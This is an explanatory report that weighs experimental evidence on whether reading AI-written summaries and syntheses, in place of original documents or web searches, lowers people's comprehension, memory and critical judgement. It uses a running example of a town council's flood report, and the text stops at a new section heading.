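# Does reading and summarising long documents with AI degrade human comprehension and critical judgement?

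## What does it mean to understand a document, and how can it be tested?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are trained on text and can condense a document or answer questions about it. Many readers now use them to produce summaries, which are shorter versions of one document, and syntheses, which combine many sources into a single text, such as the answer above a page of search results. Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists have begun to measure what people understand, remember and conclude when they read these texts instead of the originals. Their findings differ, partly because "understand" covers several abilities, and a reader can have one without the others.

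An adviser to a town council has a one-page summary, written by a language model, of a 100-page consultants' report on flooding that the council will discuss that afternoon. The summary gives the consultants' recommendation (a storage basin uphill of the main shopping street) and its price, and states that a neighbouring town built such a basin in 2019 and has not flooded since. If the adviser reads the summary and can repeat the price at the meeting, that is literal retention, which means remembering what a text said without inferring anything. A councillor then asks whether the basin would cope with a storm that lasts all night. Answering this takes comprehension, because the adviser can't just repeat a sentence and has to connect parts of the report with each other and with what they already know about water. Another councillor doubts that the neighbouring town's experience proves anything.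 Weighing that doubt takes critical judgement, which means assessing whether a text's claims are supported, what it omits and what could be said against it.

Before any of this, the adviser had to decide whether one page was enough. Researchers use the term metacomprehension for a reader's estimate of how well they have understood a text, and that estimate may be wrong. An adviser who remembers the whole page may feel well prepared and still have nothing to say about the all-night storm.

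### Wording, propositions and the situation

The psychologist Walter Kintsch's construction-integration model is the best-known account of how understanding a text differs from remembering it. It distinguishes the text's exact wording, the textbase and the situation model. The textbase is the network of propositions the text expresses (idea units, each roughly one statement), and the situation model is the reader's mental picture of the situation the text describes.

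Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, illustrate the situation model with two sentences, one about a turtle sitting on a log and one about a fish swimming under the log. Readers immediately infer that the turtle was above the fish because they know about logs and water and picture the scene. In a harder example, a reader can form a correct textbase from a textbook passage on heart valves, recite the passage and report that it was about valves, but cannot work out anything about how the heart functions without some prior knowledge of how its chambers are arranged. Inference needs the situation model because a text almost never states everything, so readers have to supply the missing links.

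The theory is named for its two steps, construction and integration. In construction, the reader's mind produces more interpretations than it needs. If a sentence describes a masked gunman robbing a bank, the mind activates both the financial institution and the side of a river. In integration, activation spreads through the network of ideas and collects where the connections are dense. Money, robbery and gunman all support the financial institution and nothing supports the river, so the river drops out. On this account, understanding consists largely of building connections, which requires room in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. According to Kintsch and Rawson, two concepts form no new association if they are never in working memory together during reading.

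Memory for these levels also fades at different speeds. In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990) analysed an experiment by Susan Zimny in which people read short stories about everyday events, such as a trip to the cinema, and then judged whether they had seen particular sentences before. Some sentences came straight from the story, some were paraphrases, some were plausible inferences and some were new. Readers who accept the original sentences but reject the paraphrases still remember the wording, while those who accept the paraphrases but reject the inferences remember what the text said. Separate groups took the test immediately, after 40 minutes, after two days or after four days. Memory for wording showed up only on the immediate test. Memory for what the text said started strong and weakened, though some remained after four days, while memory for the situation stayed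 high throughout. The stories followed very familiar routines, which give readers much more help than a 100-page report on drainage would, and Kintsch and colleagues caution that forgetting rates depend on the material and the task.

### Depth of processing and offloading

An older theory tries to explain why people remember some of what they read and forget the rest. In *Levels of Processing*, Craik and Lockhart (1972) proposed that a memory is a by-product of analysing information, and that analysing its meaning leaves a longer-lasting trace than analysing its appearance or sound. Merely repeating an item keeps it in mind while a person attends to it, but does little for later memory.

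Craik and Tulving (1975), in *Depth of Processing and the Retention of Words in Episodic Memory*, tested the idea by showing 24 students one word at a time for a fifth of a second. Before each word, the students were asked about its typeface, what it rhymed with, or whether it would fit into a given sentence. They then took an unexpected recognition test. When the right answer to the question had been "yes", they recognised 15% of the words after typeface questions and 81% after sentence questions. When it had been "no", the rise was smaller, from 19% to 49%. The sentence questions took slightly longer to answer, so study time might have explained the result. But in another of their experiments, participants took longer to answer a laborious question about a word's form than an easy one about meaning, and still remembered the words less well.

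Craik and Tulving themselves pointed out that the theory is circular without an independent measure of depth, because anything well remembered can be called "deeply processed". The experiments also used single words, which are very different from reports. Nor does the theory make a simple prediction about summaries, since a reader who thinks hard about one page may process more deeply than one who reads a hundred pages without much thought.

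A reader who asks for a summary hands over the job of deciding which points of a document matter and how they fit together. This is cognitive offloading in the wide sense of handing mental work to a tool. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a research review, uses the term more narrowly for physical actions that reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. Offloading need not be a loss. Kintsch and Rawson cite evidence that headings, outlines and summaries inside a text improve readers' later recall of its topics, though those readers had the text as well.

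### Which question tests what

Suppose the flood report contains this invented passage:

> The drains under Mill Street can carry 30 millimetres of rain an hour. Rainfall has passed that rate four times in ten years, and each time water entered the shops. A basin uphill would hold back all the rain from the first two hours of a storm. The town of Harle built such a basin in 2019 and has not flooded since.

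| What the question probes | Question | What a good answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for wording | Did the passage say "water entered the shops" or "the shops flooded"? | The exact phrase |
| Literal retention | How much rain an hour can the drains carry? | One proposition: 30 millimetres |
| Comprehension | Rain falls at 40 millimetres an hour for five hours. Do the shops stay dry? | No. The basin is full after two hours, and the drains cannot carry what follows |
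| Critical judgement | Does Harle's record show that the basin works? | Not by itself. The passage does not say how often Harle flooded before, or whether a heavy storm has hit it since |
| Metacomprehension | How many of these questions do you expect to get right? | An estimate close to the actual score |

No single sentence in the passage answers the comprehension question. The reader must combine the capacity of the drains with the limit of the basin, and must also know that a full basin holds no more water, which the passage never mentions. An experiment with only questions about millimetres might find no difference between two groups who would give the council opposite advice.

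A wrong answer can also come from either the summary or the reader, and a low score alone does not show which. If the one-page summary left out the two-hour limit, the adviser could not have worked out the right answer from it. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of science news written by language models, describes articles that were on topic but omitted or blurred a key relation, which made the matching test question hard or impossible to answer from the article alone. If the summary did include the limit but the adviser never connected it with the drains, the adviser's reading was at fault.

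### Compared with what?

Researchers have used four comparisons to study whether AI summaries harm understanding, and a result from one does not determine the results of the others.

Studies comparing summaries with full texts have had mixed results. *A comparison of texts and their summaries* (Reder and Anderson, 1980) found that people who read human-written summaries of the main points of college textbook chapters remembered more than people who read the chapters, whether tested after 20 minutes, a week or 6 to 12 months. But according to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, Etkin and colleagues found that people with strong reading skills understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, possibly because the summaries left out details needed for good comprehension. The choice of test questions strongly affects such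 comparisons, because a test of main points favours summaries, which contain little else.

Whether it matters that an AI wrote the summary is a separate question. A fair test compares an AI summary with a human-written text of the same length, but matching the lengths is hard. *ReLay* (2026) compared AI and human-written plain-language summaries of research. The AI summaries averaged 285 words and the human ones 398, and readers of the AI summaries could also converse with the model. A difference in comprehension could therefore come from the writing, the length or the conversation.

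A third line of research compares an AI synthesis with ordinary web search. People who search have to choose sources, open them and reconcile them, and these experiments test whether doing so teaches them anything that a finished answer does not. The comparison is difficult because the two groups usually read different material. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) avoided this problem by building its AI text solely from the headlines and snippets that every participant saw, and reading times did not differ significantly between the groups. This design isolates the effect of the added AI text but leaves out most of what people do when they search.

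Finally, researchers compare a model combined with the reader's own work against either one alone. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues did this in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, with school pupils who used a language model, took notes or did both. Of the four designs, this one comes closest to testing how someone who is going to use a model should use it.

All four assume that the reader would otherwise have read something, which is often untrue. In August 2025 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told member states that one in five UN reports gets fewer than 1,000 downloads, and that a download does not necessarily mean anyone reads it, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (2025). *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, an older study by Doemeland and Trevino, found that more than 31% of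 the bank's policy reports had never been downloaded. The UN's review of how it carries out its mandates, *UN80 Initiative* (2025), proposes AI tools that would, among other things, give member states summarised information for their decisions. An accurate one-page summary, whatever it leaves out, is a gain for a delegate who would never have opened the document, but it may be a loss for an adviser who would have read all hundred pages. An experiment that pays its control group to read the full text measures only the effect on readers like the adviser.

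### Reading the numbers

People who choose summaries in daily life may have less time, interest or background knowledge than people who read to the end, and any of these differences could lower their scores. Experimenters therefore assign the texts at random, so that with enough participants such differences roughly even out between the groups.

The timing of the test also matters. Zimny's results suggest that a quiz straight after reading can give readers credit for things they will forget by the end of the day. Kreijkes and colleagues waited three days before testing their pupils and did not tell them about the test in advance. An immediate test may suit an adviser who speaks to the council within the hour, but it is a much weaker measure of what a student will remember in next month's lessons.

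To compare results from tests with different scales, researchers convert them into an effect size, d: the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much scores vary, the standard deviation. Suppose readers of a full report average 14 points out of 20 and readers of a summary 12.5, with a standard deviation of 3 in both groups. Then

d = (14 − 12.5) / 3 = 0.5.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means about 69% of the full-report readers score above the average summary reader, so the two groups still overlap a great deal.

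The value of d depends on which standard deviation researchers divide by, so it helps to check this before comparing two studies. When every participant tries both conditions, researchers can divide by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores, as Kreijkes and colleagues did. If those differences had a standard deviation of 2, the same gap of 1.5 points would give d = 0.75, even though the readers' learning would not have changed. The value of d also doesn't show which points were missing, and the two-hour limit might be the only one that matters to the town council.

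### Work removed or effort freed

People who worry about AI summaries argue from the theories above that readers build a situation model and form lasting memories by selecting, connecting and filling gaps, so a reader who is given a summary skips the work that produces understanding. People who welcome summaries reply that much of the effort of reading doesn't involve these activities, and that reading repetitive material uses up attention that could go into harder thinking. Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, note that offloading can improve performance on demanding tasks, though their study concerned short-term memory, not documents.

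Both sides cite the pocket calculator. In *The calculator analogy*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) review its history and find that it mostly supports the optimists. Four meta-analyses found small to moderate, largely positive effects on mathematical learning and no general erosion of skill. Students who practised with calculators but sat their tests without them showed little gain and no loss. Voinea and colleagues nevertheless think the analogy fails, because a student with a calculator still has to frame the problem and interpret the result, whereas a language model can do both of these too. When it summarises a document, the model picks out what matters, condenses it and often supplies the conclusion.

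However, those who worry that AI weakens comprehension cannot assume that readers who do more of the work understand more. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) compared ways of annotating a document, ranging from notes written by the model to notes readers wrote themselves, in some cases with questions or feedback from the model. Readers who wrote their own notes kept less closely to the text's wording, which suggests deeper processing, but the methods that involved readers more were not associated with higher comprehension scores. All of these readers were annotating the document itself, so the result is weak evidence about people who see only a summary.

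The two positions make different predictions. If summaries remove the work that produces understanding, their readers should do worse on comprehension questions even when the summary contains every fact the answer requires. If summaries free effort, readers given the same total time should use the time they save and do better on questions of critical judgement. This improvement depends on whether people spend the saved time thinking about the document or move on to the next one.

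## Do people understand a text less well when they study it with a model?

Between March and July 2024, Kreijkes and colleagues ran an experiment with 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven schools in England. Each pupil studied two short history passages, one about apartheid in South Africa and one about the Cuban Missile Crisis. Every pupil studied one passage using only a chatbot. For the other passage, one group only took notes, and a second group took notes and used the chatbot. In a second session three days later, the pupils sat a test they had not expected. The researchers excluded 61 pupils, mostly because they had missed that session, and analysed the other 344.

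Each pupil worked in two ways, so the researchers could compare two scores from the same person, and differences in reading ability between groups could not bias the result. Pupils spent 10 to 15 minutes on each passage with the text in front of them. Beforehand, they received instructions and a video on active reading techniques, such as picking out key ideas and looking for connections. The test began with free recall, in which pupils wrote down whatever they remembered. They then answered three comprehension questions and 18 questions on literal retention.

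| Measure (maximum score) | Model alone | Compared with | Gap in percentage points | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (12) | 4.00 | Notes alone: 4.89 | 7.4 | 0.38 |
| Literal retention (20) | 8.83 | Notes alone: 10.80 | 9.9 | 0.44 |
| Free recall (50) | 4.32 | Notes alone: 5.36 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Comprehension (12) | 3.80 | Model plus notes: 4.11 | 2.6 | 0.14 |
| Literal retention (20) | 8.95 | Model plus notes: 9.68 | 3.7 | 0.13 |
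| Free recall (50) | 4.32 | Model plus notes: 4.20 | −0.2 | −0.02 |

Pupils scored higher with notes than with the chatbot on all three measures, by a little over a fifth on comprehension and literal retention. Adding notes to the chatbot raised those two scores much less, by amounts that were barely statistically significant, and did not improve free recall. The effect size (d) for notes over the chatbot barely changes when it is calculated from the standard deviation of the scores instead of the standard deviation of each pupil's differences. Calculated that way, it is 0.36 for comprehension and 0.48 for literal retention.

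### Why notes did better

Pupils spent about 0.8 minutes less on the task with the chatbot than with notes, and 1.5 minutes less than when they used both. But time on task did not predict their scores, and including it in the analysis did not change the effects.

Kreijkes and colleagues think the difference comes from how much selecting and rephrasing the pupils did themselves. The notes of pupils who had both tools give this explanation some support. These pupils wrote about as many words as those who only took notes, but often used the chatbot's wording. For about a quarter of them, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes matched the chatbot's output, and for one in six the overlap was above 90%. Copying could explain why adding notes helped so little, though dividing attention between two tools could have had the same effect. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest an experiment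 that blocks pasting, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The pupils' messages to the chatbot point to another possible reason. Of 4,929 messages, 2,265 asked for background or further explanation, for instance about Nelson Mandela's life or why America was afraid of communism. The test covered only the passages, so it didn't measure what pupils learned about Mandela's life. Some of the deficit may therefore come from pupils learning different things, but the experiment can't show how much. Only 588 messages, about 12%, asked for a summary. Most of these pupils were asking questions about a text they were reading, unlike the adviser who only has time to read a one-page summary of a hundred-page document.

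### Compared with ordinary reading

The experiment had no group that only read the passages, because Kreijkes and colleagues had too few pupils and assumed that almost anything beyond passive reading would beat it. This matters because only about half of the pupils said they often or always took notes when reading for school. For the rest, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is just reading the passage, and the experiment doesn't show which is better. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is also several generations old. A newer one would probably explain things better, but better explanations don't make pupils do more of the thinking.

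A master's thesis at the University of Maryland comes closer to the missing comparison. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh (2026) gave 273 undergraduates six passages of about 900 words on topics in the natural and social sciences. The students read each passage for five minutes and later studied it for another five. One group reread the passage. Another had the passage alongside GPT-4o's outline of the main points. The rest had the same outline with 20 multiple-choice blanks, each with four options. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test with eight memory questions and five comprehension questions per passage.

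Klopukh expected the guides to help, but found no difference between using a guide and rereading the text on either kind of question. For comprehension, the data were seven to eight times more likely if the two worked equally well than if they did not. Students with the fill-in version did better on questions whose answers had appeared among the blanks, but even on those questions the evidence that they outperformed the rereaders was weak.

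This is decent evidence that an AI outline does no harm to someone who has already read the text and still has it on the screen. But Klopukh edited the outlines to include everything the comprehension questions required, which an ordinary user can't do without knowing the questions. Participants also took the test right after studying, not several days later as in the English schools, so it would not have shown a difference in lasting memory.

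Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from access to AI. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. All the students had an introductory text of about 1,300 words and could search the web. Half could also use AI, and about 70% of those did. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students without access averaged 56.3%, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points more (d = 0.28). After a week, students without access averaged 50.0% and the advantage had shrunk to 3.9 points (d = 0.21), which could be due to chance.

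Cheating accounts for part of the immediate gain. Students with access to AI were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the AI group's advantage to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

The immediate gain of 7 points is about as large as the 7-point loss in comprehension among the English pupils. Contractor and Reyes point out that Kreijkes and colleagues compared the chatbot with an active study method, whereas the Middlebury comparison group studied however they liked. Both Middlebury groups also had to write an essay, so most students with AI still had to use what they had read, while the English pupils with just a chatbot had to write only messages to it. These differences could explain the opposite results, but the Middlebury students were also older, were mostly used to AI, had a better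 model and were competing for prizes, any of which could also have affected the results.

What students did with AI may matter more than whether they had it. Contractor and Reyes had an assistant read the chat logs and sort the users by how they used the AI. The 61% who worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, were still 0.24 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group after a week. The 9% who had it do the work were 0.24 behind. But that second group had fewer than ten students, and they chose to work that way, so they may have been less interested in the topic. Only 16% of students with access used ChatGPT to summarise the reading.

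### When the summary replaces the text

All of these students could read the full text. *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages* (Etkin, Etkin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a summary replaces the text. The researchers recruited Americans aged 18 to 22 online and analysed data from 195. Each participant worked through five passages from practice papers for the ACT, a US college admission test: one without AI and four with different tools built on GPT-4. One tool showed a summary instead of the passage. The other three kept the full text and added an outline with collapsible sections, a chatbot that answered questions, or a "Socratic" chatbot that discussed the passage by asking questions. After each passage, participants answered the ten official multiple-choice questions from memory, seeing an excerpt only when a question referred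 to particular lines.

Etkin and colleagues concluded that AI tools help weaker readers and harm stronger ones. They split the participants into two halves by their scores on the passage without AI, then compared each half's scores with and without the tools. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and the first column is the average of the two halves, weighted by size.

| Tool | All 195 readers | Below the median without AI (71) | At or above it (124) |
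|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68.8 | 44.9 | 82.5 |
| Summary instead of the text | 62.5 | 55.4 | 66.5 |
| Text as an outline | 67.9 | 60.0 | 72.4 |
| Text plus question-answering chatbot | 68.2 | 56.2 | 75.1 |
| Text plus Socratic chatbot | 71.5 | 63.0 | 76.3 |

Regression to the mean can make a tool seem to raise the scores of the weaker half and lower those of the stronger half, which is the pattern every tool shows here. A score on ten questions is partly luck. Some people landed in the upper half because they guessed well or got a passage on a subject they knew, and they could not count on the same luck with the next passage. Others landed in the lower half through bad luck and would do better next time with or without a tool. The distortion can be large. The question-answering chatbot changed the average of all readers by less than one point, yet the split makes it look as though it raised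 the weaker half's scores by 11 points and lowered the stronger half's by 7.

Etkin and colleagues also sorted participants by their past results on the SAT or ACT, the two main US admission tests. This avoids the problem, because luck on an old exam is unrelated to luck on the new quiz. With the summary, quiz scores fell from 66.2% to 61.5% among those with lower exam scores, from 62.1% to 56.8% among those who had never taken either exam, and from 76.5% to 67.6% among those with higher exam scores. Only the last drop was statistically significant (d = 0.35). Weaker readers gained more than 10 points from summaries in the first analysis, but in this one they gained nothing and may even have lost a little.

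Summaries lowered scores by about 6 percentage points across all readers, a result that doesn't depend on how people were sorted into groups. The drop was statistically significant only among good readers, but the experiment does not establish that they lose more than others. The drops were roughly 5, 5 and 9 points in groups of 53 to 71 people, and differences of that size between such groups could easily be chance. Stronger readers may well lose more, because they would have taken more from the original. Weaker readers did best with the Socratic chatbot, which raised scores from 66.2% to 71.7% among those with lower exam results and from 62.1% to 70.2% among those with none. Those readers had the whole passage as well as a chatbot that made them talk about it.

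Even the lower-scoring groups tended to have exam results above the national average, so the experiment doesn't show how adults who struggle with ordinary prose would do. For them, a simpler version may be the only one they can follow. *ReLay* tested whether education or health literacy predicted how much 50 adults reading about medical research gained from interactive AI summaries compared with human-written ones. Neither did so reliably, but a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference.

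The cause of the 6-point loss is also unclear. Etkin and colleagues suspect that the summaries left out detail, but people may also think less when they read summaries. To find out, researchers would have to separately score the questions that readers could still answer from the summary.

### Whether readers can tell

People choose how to study partly by what feels useful, but pupils in the English schools learned less from the method they found more helpful. Those who tried both methods rated the chatbot as more helpful than notes, by 0.41 on a five-point scale, and as more enjoyable and less difficult. The chatbot was preferred by 42.0% and notes by 26.9%, while the rest had no preference or were unsure. Pupils thought they had done equally well on both tasks, but three days later they remembered and understood more of the passage they had taken notes on. Among pupils who could compare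 using the chatbot alone with using it alongside notes, 50.5% preferred the combination and 16.2% preferred the chatbot alone.

Klopukh's students misjudged how well they understood the text even without AI. They predicted their test scores after the first reading and again after the study phase. The re-readers' predictions were 5 percentage points too high at first and 11 points too high after re-reading. With the plain outline, the error grew from 8 points to 15, which was not reliably worse than re-reading. Only the students who filled in blanks kept their error steady, at 6 points. Seeing familiar material again seems to make readers more confident, whoever wrote it. Filling in blanks may have prevented this by showing students what they didn't know.

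At Middlebury, students who were allowed to use AI rated their knowledge about the same as those who were not, even though they scored higher. Students who were not allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their own scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, far more than the measured effect of 3.9. Students who were allowed to use it guessed 3.0.

### From 400 words to 100 pages

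The English pupils' history passages were 385 and 386 words long. Other experiments used longer texts, of about 500 words in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, 900 in Klopukh's thesis and 1,300 at Middlebury. A 100-page report with 400 words on a page has 40,000 words, about a hundred times as many as one of the pupils' passages. At 250 words a minute, which Contractor and Reyes give as a typical reading speed for college students, one of those passages takes about a minute and a half to read and the report takes two hours and forty minutes. The pupils had to spend at least ten minutes on each passage, long enough to read it six times, so they didn't need a summary to save time.

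The result from the English schools probably applies best to the few pages of a long report that someone studies closely. For those pages, taking notes is likely to work better than chatting with a model, at least for teenagers facing a test. Etkin and colleagues' experiment is the closer match for pages that a reader knows only from a summary, but like the schools study, it used passages that people can read in minutes.

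Summaries could be more or less harmful when the document is longer. A one-page summary keeps about 1% of a 100-page report, so it must leave out far more than a summary of an exam passage. But a longer document is also harder to understand by reading all of it. If the flood report gives the capacity of the drains on page 12 and the two-hour limit of the basin on page 80, a reader may never have both facts in mind at once and so, on Kintsch and Rawson's account, would not connect them. A summary that puts the two facts side by side could help the reader see that the shops will flood in an all-night storm.

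The evidence on longer texts that favours summaries is old. Reder and Anderson's textbook experiments date from 1980 and used summaries written by people. Those summaries helped readers remember main points, but the councillor's question about the all-night storm is about a detail.

Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regulated Reading with AI Support*, followed students for eight weeks and saw some of them read AI summaries first to decide which sections to read closely. This may be the most sensible way to use a summary of a long report, but none of the experiments above tested it. It works only if the summary points to the right sections. An adviser whose summary mentions the basin's price but not its limit may study the chapter on costs and skip the one on storms.

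People may also be more diligent in an hour-long experiment than they usually are. *Supporting Students' Reading and Cognition with AI* (2025) analysed 124 sessions in which undergraduates used AI on course readings, and found that they drifted towards passive reading over several weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the drift could have come from tiredness or a growing workload rather than from AI. Still, pupils who have just watched a video on active reading, with a researcher or teacher in the room, are probably more careful than they would be at home in the tenth week of term.

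In December 2025, Stadler, Richters and colleagues published the design of an experiment, *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts Versus Traditional Reading for Learning From Medical Articles*. Resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) would learn from medical research papers either by reading them in full or by listening to AI-generated podcasts that summarise them. The researchers expect the difference in learning to depend on whether a paper is narrative or technical. The experiment would bring the evidence much closer to the documents people want summarised, but any gap between the groups could come from listening rather than reading, as well as from what the podcasts leave out.

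## Does an AI synthesis teach less than human-written sources?

Summaries, outlines and podcasts condense a document somebody has already chosen. But people often start with only a question, such as how to grow vegetables or what happened in an old strike, and can either read the pages a search engine lists or have a language model write a synthesis. Two sets of experiments from late 2025 seem to conflict on whether people learn less from the synthesis. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, concluded that people gain shallower knowledge from a model than from web links. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, found that people remember more facts from an AI summary than from an expert blog post or a Wikipedia article.

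### Gathering sources or getting an answer

Melumad and Yun, both professors of marketing, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. In most of them, participants were randomly assigned to learn about an everyday topic using either a model such as ChatGPT or a standard Google search, and then wrote advice on it to a friend. They could search or prompt for as long as they liked, as Melumad (2025) explains in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*.

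*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) compares people who learned from a model with people who searched the web. In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden and wrote advice for that friend. In this and similar later experiments, people who used a model spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things than the web searchers. They also put less thought and time into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and varied less from person to person.

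In an experiment described in infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators read advice without knowing whether its writers had learned about the topic from an AI model or a web search. They rated the model users' advice as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

In two experiments by Melumad and Yun, people who read a synthesis still did worse than those given web links. The first tested the simplest explanation for the gap, that web searchers came across more varied information. Its 1,979 participants could enter only one query, and all got the same facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The second tested whether the gap arose because people approach Google and ChatGPT differently, so everyone used Google. One group learned about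 healthier living from the standard links and the other from AI Overview, the synthesis that Google places above its links.

Melumad and Yun also tried to fix the problem by giving people a version of ChatGPT that listed web links next to its answers. About 800 people took part, and only about one in four opened a link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. As a group, the people given links still reported shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary search. Because so few opened a link, this is evidence about the effect of offering links and doesn't show how much people learn when they follow them.

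Melumad attributes the difference to "friction". People who search have to find sources, interpret them and fit them together, and she thinks this work gives them a deeper and more original understanding of the topic. Her explanation is consistent with Kintsch's account of understanding as building connections. But the web searchers also spent longer on the material, and the extra time alone could have helped them.

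### What written advice can show

The main weakness of these experiments is that advice is an indirect measure of knowledge. Someone may know ten useful things about tomatoes but write down only four because the task doesn't interest them. Model users also cared less about their advice, so their shorter texts could reflect less knowledge, less effort, or both. As Hedrih points out, participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so those who wanted to finish quickly had little reason to write more. Later experiments gave the same result with topics that mattered to participants, which makes boredom less likely to explain the whole gap.

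Participants' reports of their own learning are even weaker evidence. *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025), published by Yun's university, New Mexico State, reports that people felt they had learned less from a synthesis even when the facts were identical. They may have been right, but they may also have judged their learning by how hard they had worked. By contrast, *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, an article on language models in higher education, describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than students who studied in traditional ways, but scored lower on a test.

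Seven experiments that agree are good evidence that the loss exists, but it could still be small, because with samples this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If the 1,104 people in the first experiment were split evenly between the two tools, a difference of only d = 0.12 would have been significant.

Asking participants for advice tests something a quiz would miss, because many people read so that they can advise others. Advisers are worse off if listeners find their advice less informative and are less inclined to take it. However, the evaluators did not check whether the advice was correct, so the experiments show that it was less convincing and less detailed, not that it was wrong more often.

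The sameness of the advice matters more when more people are giving it. A friend who asks one person about vegetables loses nothing if other people would have written much the same advice. But a council is worse off if every member's adviser has put the same question to the same model, because a point that the synthesis left out may never come up.

### The same facts in shorter sentences

Karell and colleagues had participants read a finished text of about 500 words, with no searching, and then answer factual questions about it. In the first study, 193 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919. One group read a text adapted from a blog post by labour historians at the University of Washington, and the other read a summary by GPT-4o. Those who read the AI summary answered more questions correctly (d = 0.48).

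The AI had an advantage in this study. The researchers had GPT-4o write five test questions from the historians' text. In a separate session, they gave it those questions with their answers and asked for an overview that contained the information. The historians had written their text without knowing what the test would cover. Karell and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a best case for AI, although GPT-4o did not simply put the answers at the top of its text.

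The second study removed most of this advantage. Its 1,912 participants matched the US population on characteristics such as age, education and income. They read about the Seattle strike and the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups formed in 1968 whose protests led many American universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia articles, lightly edited to match the AI summaries in length. The rest read one of three AI versions: a plain summary, one with a conservative slant or one with a liberal slant. This time GPT-4o wrote the questions after the texts were written, using only facts that appeared in all of them, and the researchers chose three for each event.

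The advantage of the AI summary over Wikipedia was again d = 0.48, about as large as the advantage in literal retention that English pupils got from taking notes instead of using a chatbot. Telling readers that an AI had written the text made no significant difference. Readers of the slanted versions also remembered more facts than readers of Wikipedia, although Karell's group has found elsewhere that such slant can shift readers' opinions. The benefit appeared at every level of income, education and digital skill. The 115 Black participants were the only group for whom it was too uncertain to count as established.

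Karell and colleagues think the AI texts were easier to read. Their sentences tended to be shorter than Wikipedia's, and they did better on two standard readability measures, Flesch-Kincaid and SMOG. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Cutting the average sentence from 25 words to 15 therefore lowers the estimated reading level by about four grades, even if every fact stays in. Shorter sentences plausibly leave readers more attention for the content, but the researchers could not test this with so few texts, because the AI and human versions differed in other ways that might matter just as much. An experiment could test it by having an editor shorten the sentences of the Wikipedia article and change nothing else.

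If readability is the reason, the benefit depends mostly on how plainly a text is written, not on whether AI wrote it. A human editor could also provide it, but models produce plain prose in seconds on topics for which nobody has paid an editor.

The test was narrow. Participants answered straight after reading, so nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted until the next day. Three questions per event cover very little of a 500-word text. Every question had to be answerable from all the versions, so facts that appeared only in the Wikipedia article were never tested. This makes the comparison of the writing fair, but the study could not have detected a loss from anything the AI summaries left out. A Wikipedia article trimmed to length may also read less smoothly than one written at that length.

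### How both results can hold

Participants in Karell and colleagues' experiments read one finished text, either a Wikipedia text or an AI summary, so neither group had to find and compare sources. Melumad and Yun compared people who read a finished text with people who had to find and compare sources themselves. It is quite possible that AI prose is easier to learn from than human prose of the same length, and that finding and reconciling several sources teaches more than reading either.

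The outcomes also differed. Suppose a friend wants to grow tomatoes on a shady balcony. Someone who has just read a clear synthesis will probably be able to answer a quiz question about how many hours of sun tomatoes need. To give good advice, they would also have to see that the balcony may not get enough sun and suggest something else, such as lettuce. Someone who has read three gardeners disagreeing about shade may be better prepared to do this, even if they have forgotten the exact number of hours.

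Melumad has no objection to asking a model for a quick factual answer, but she warns against relying on AI syntheses alone for knowledge that a person wants to apply more widely. According to infoDOCKET, she and Yun see the greatest disadvantage of these syntheses when people want to learn how to do something. Karell and colleagues cite Melumad and Yun as the reason future studies should measure more than immediate recall.

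The model users in Melumad and Yun's experiments also mentioned fewer concrete facts, which is odd if AI texts are especially good at conveying facts. The most likely explanation is that a quiz prompts people for each fact, whereas people writing on a blank page have to decide what to mention. But the model users may also have known fewer facts because they had spent less time reading.

To find out whether an AI synthesis teaches less, researchers would have to give the same knowledge test to people who read one and people who searched for sources themselves, preferably after a week. The experiment at Middlebury College came close, and its results are some evidence that access to AI need not lower test scores. But the students who had AI also had web search and an introductory text, so the experiment did not test AI as a replacement for them.

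### Asking questions before reading

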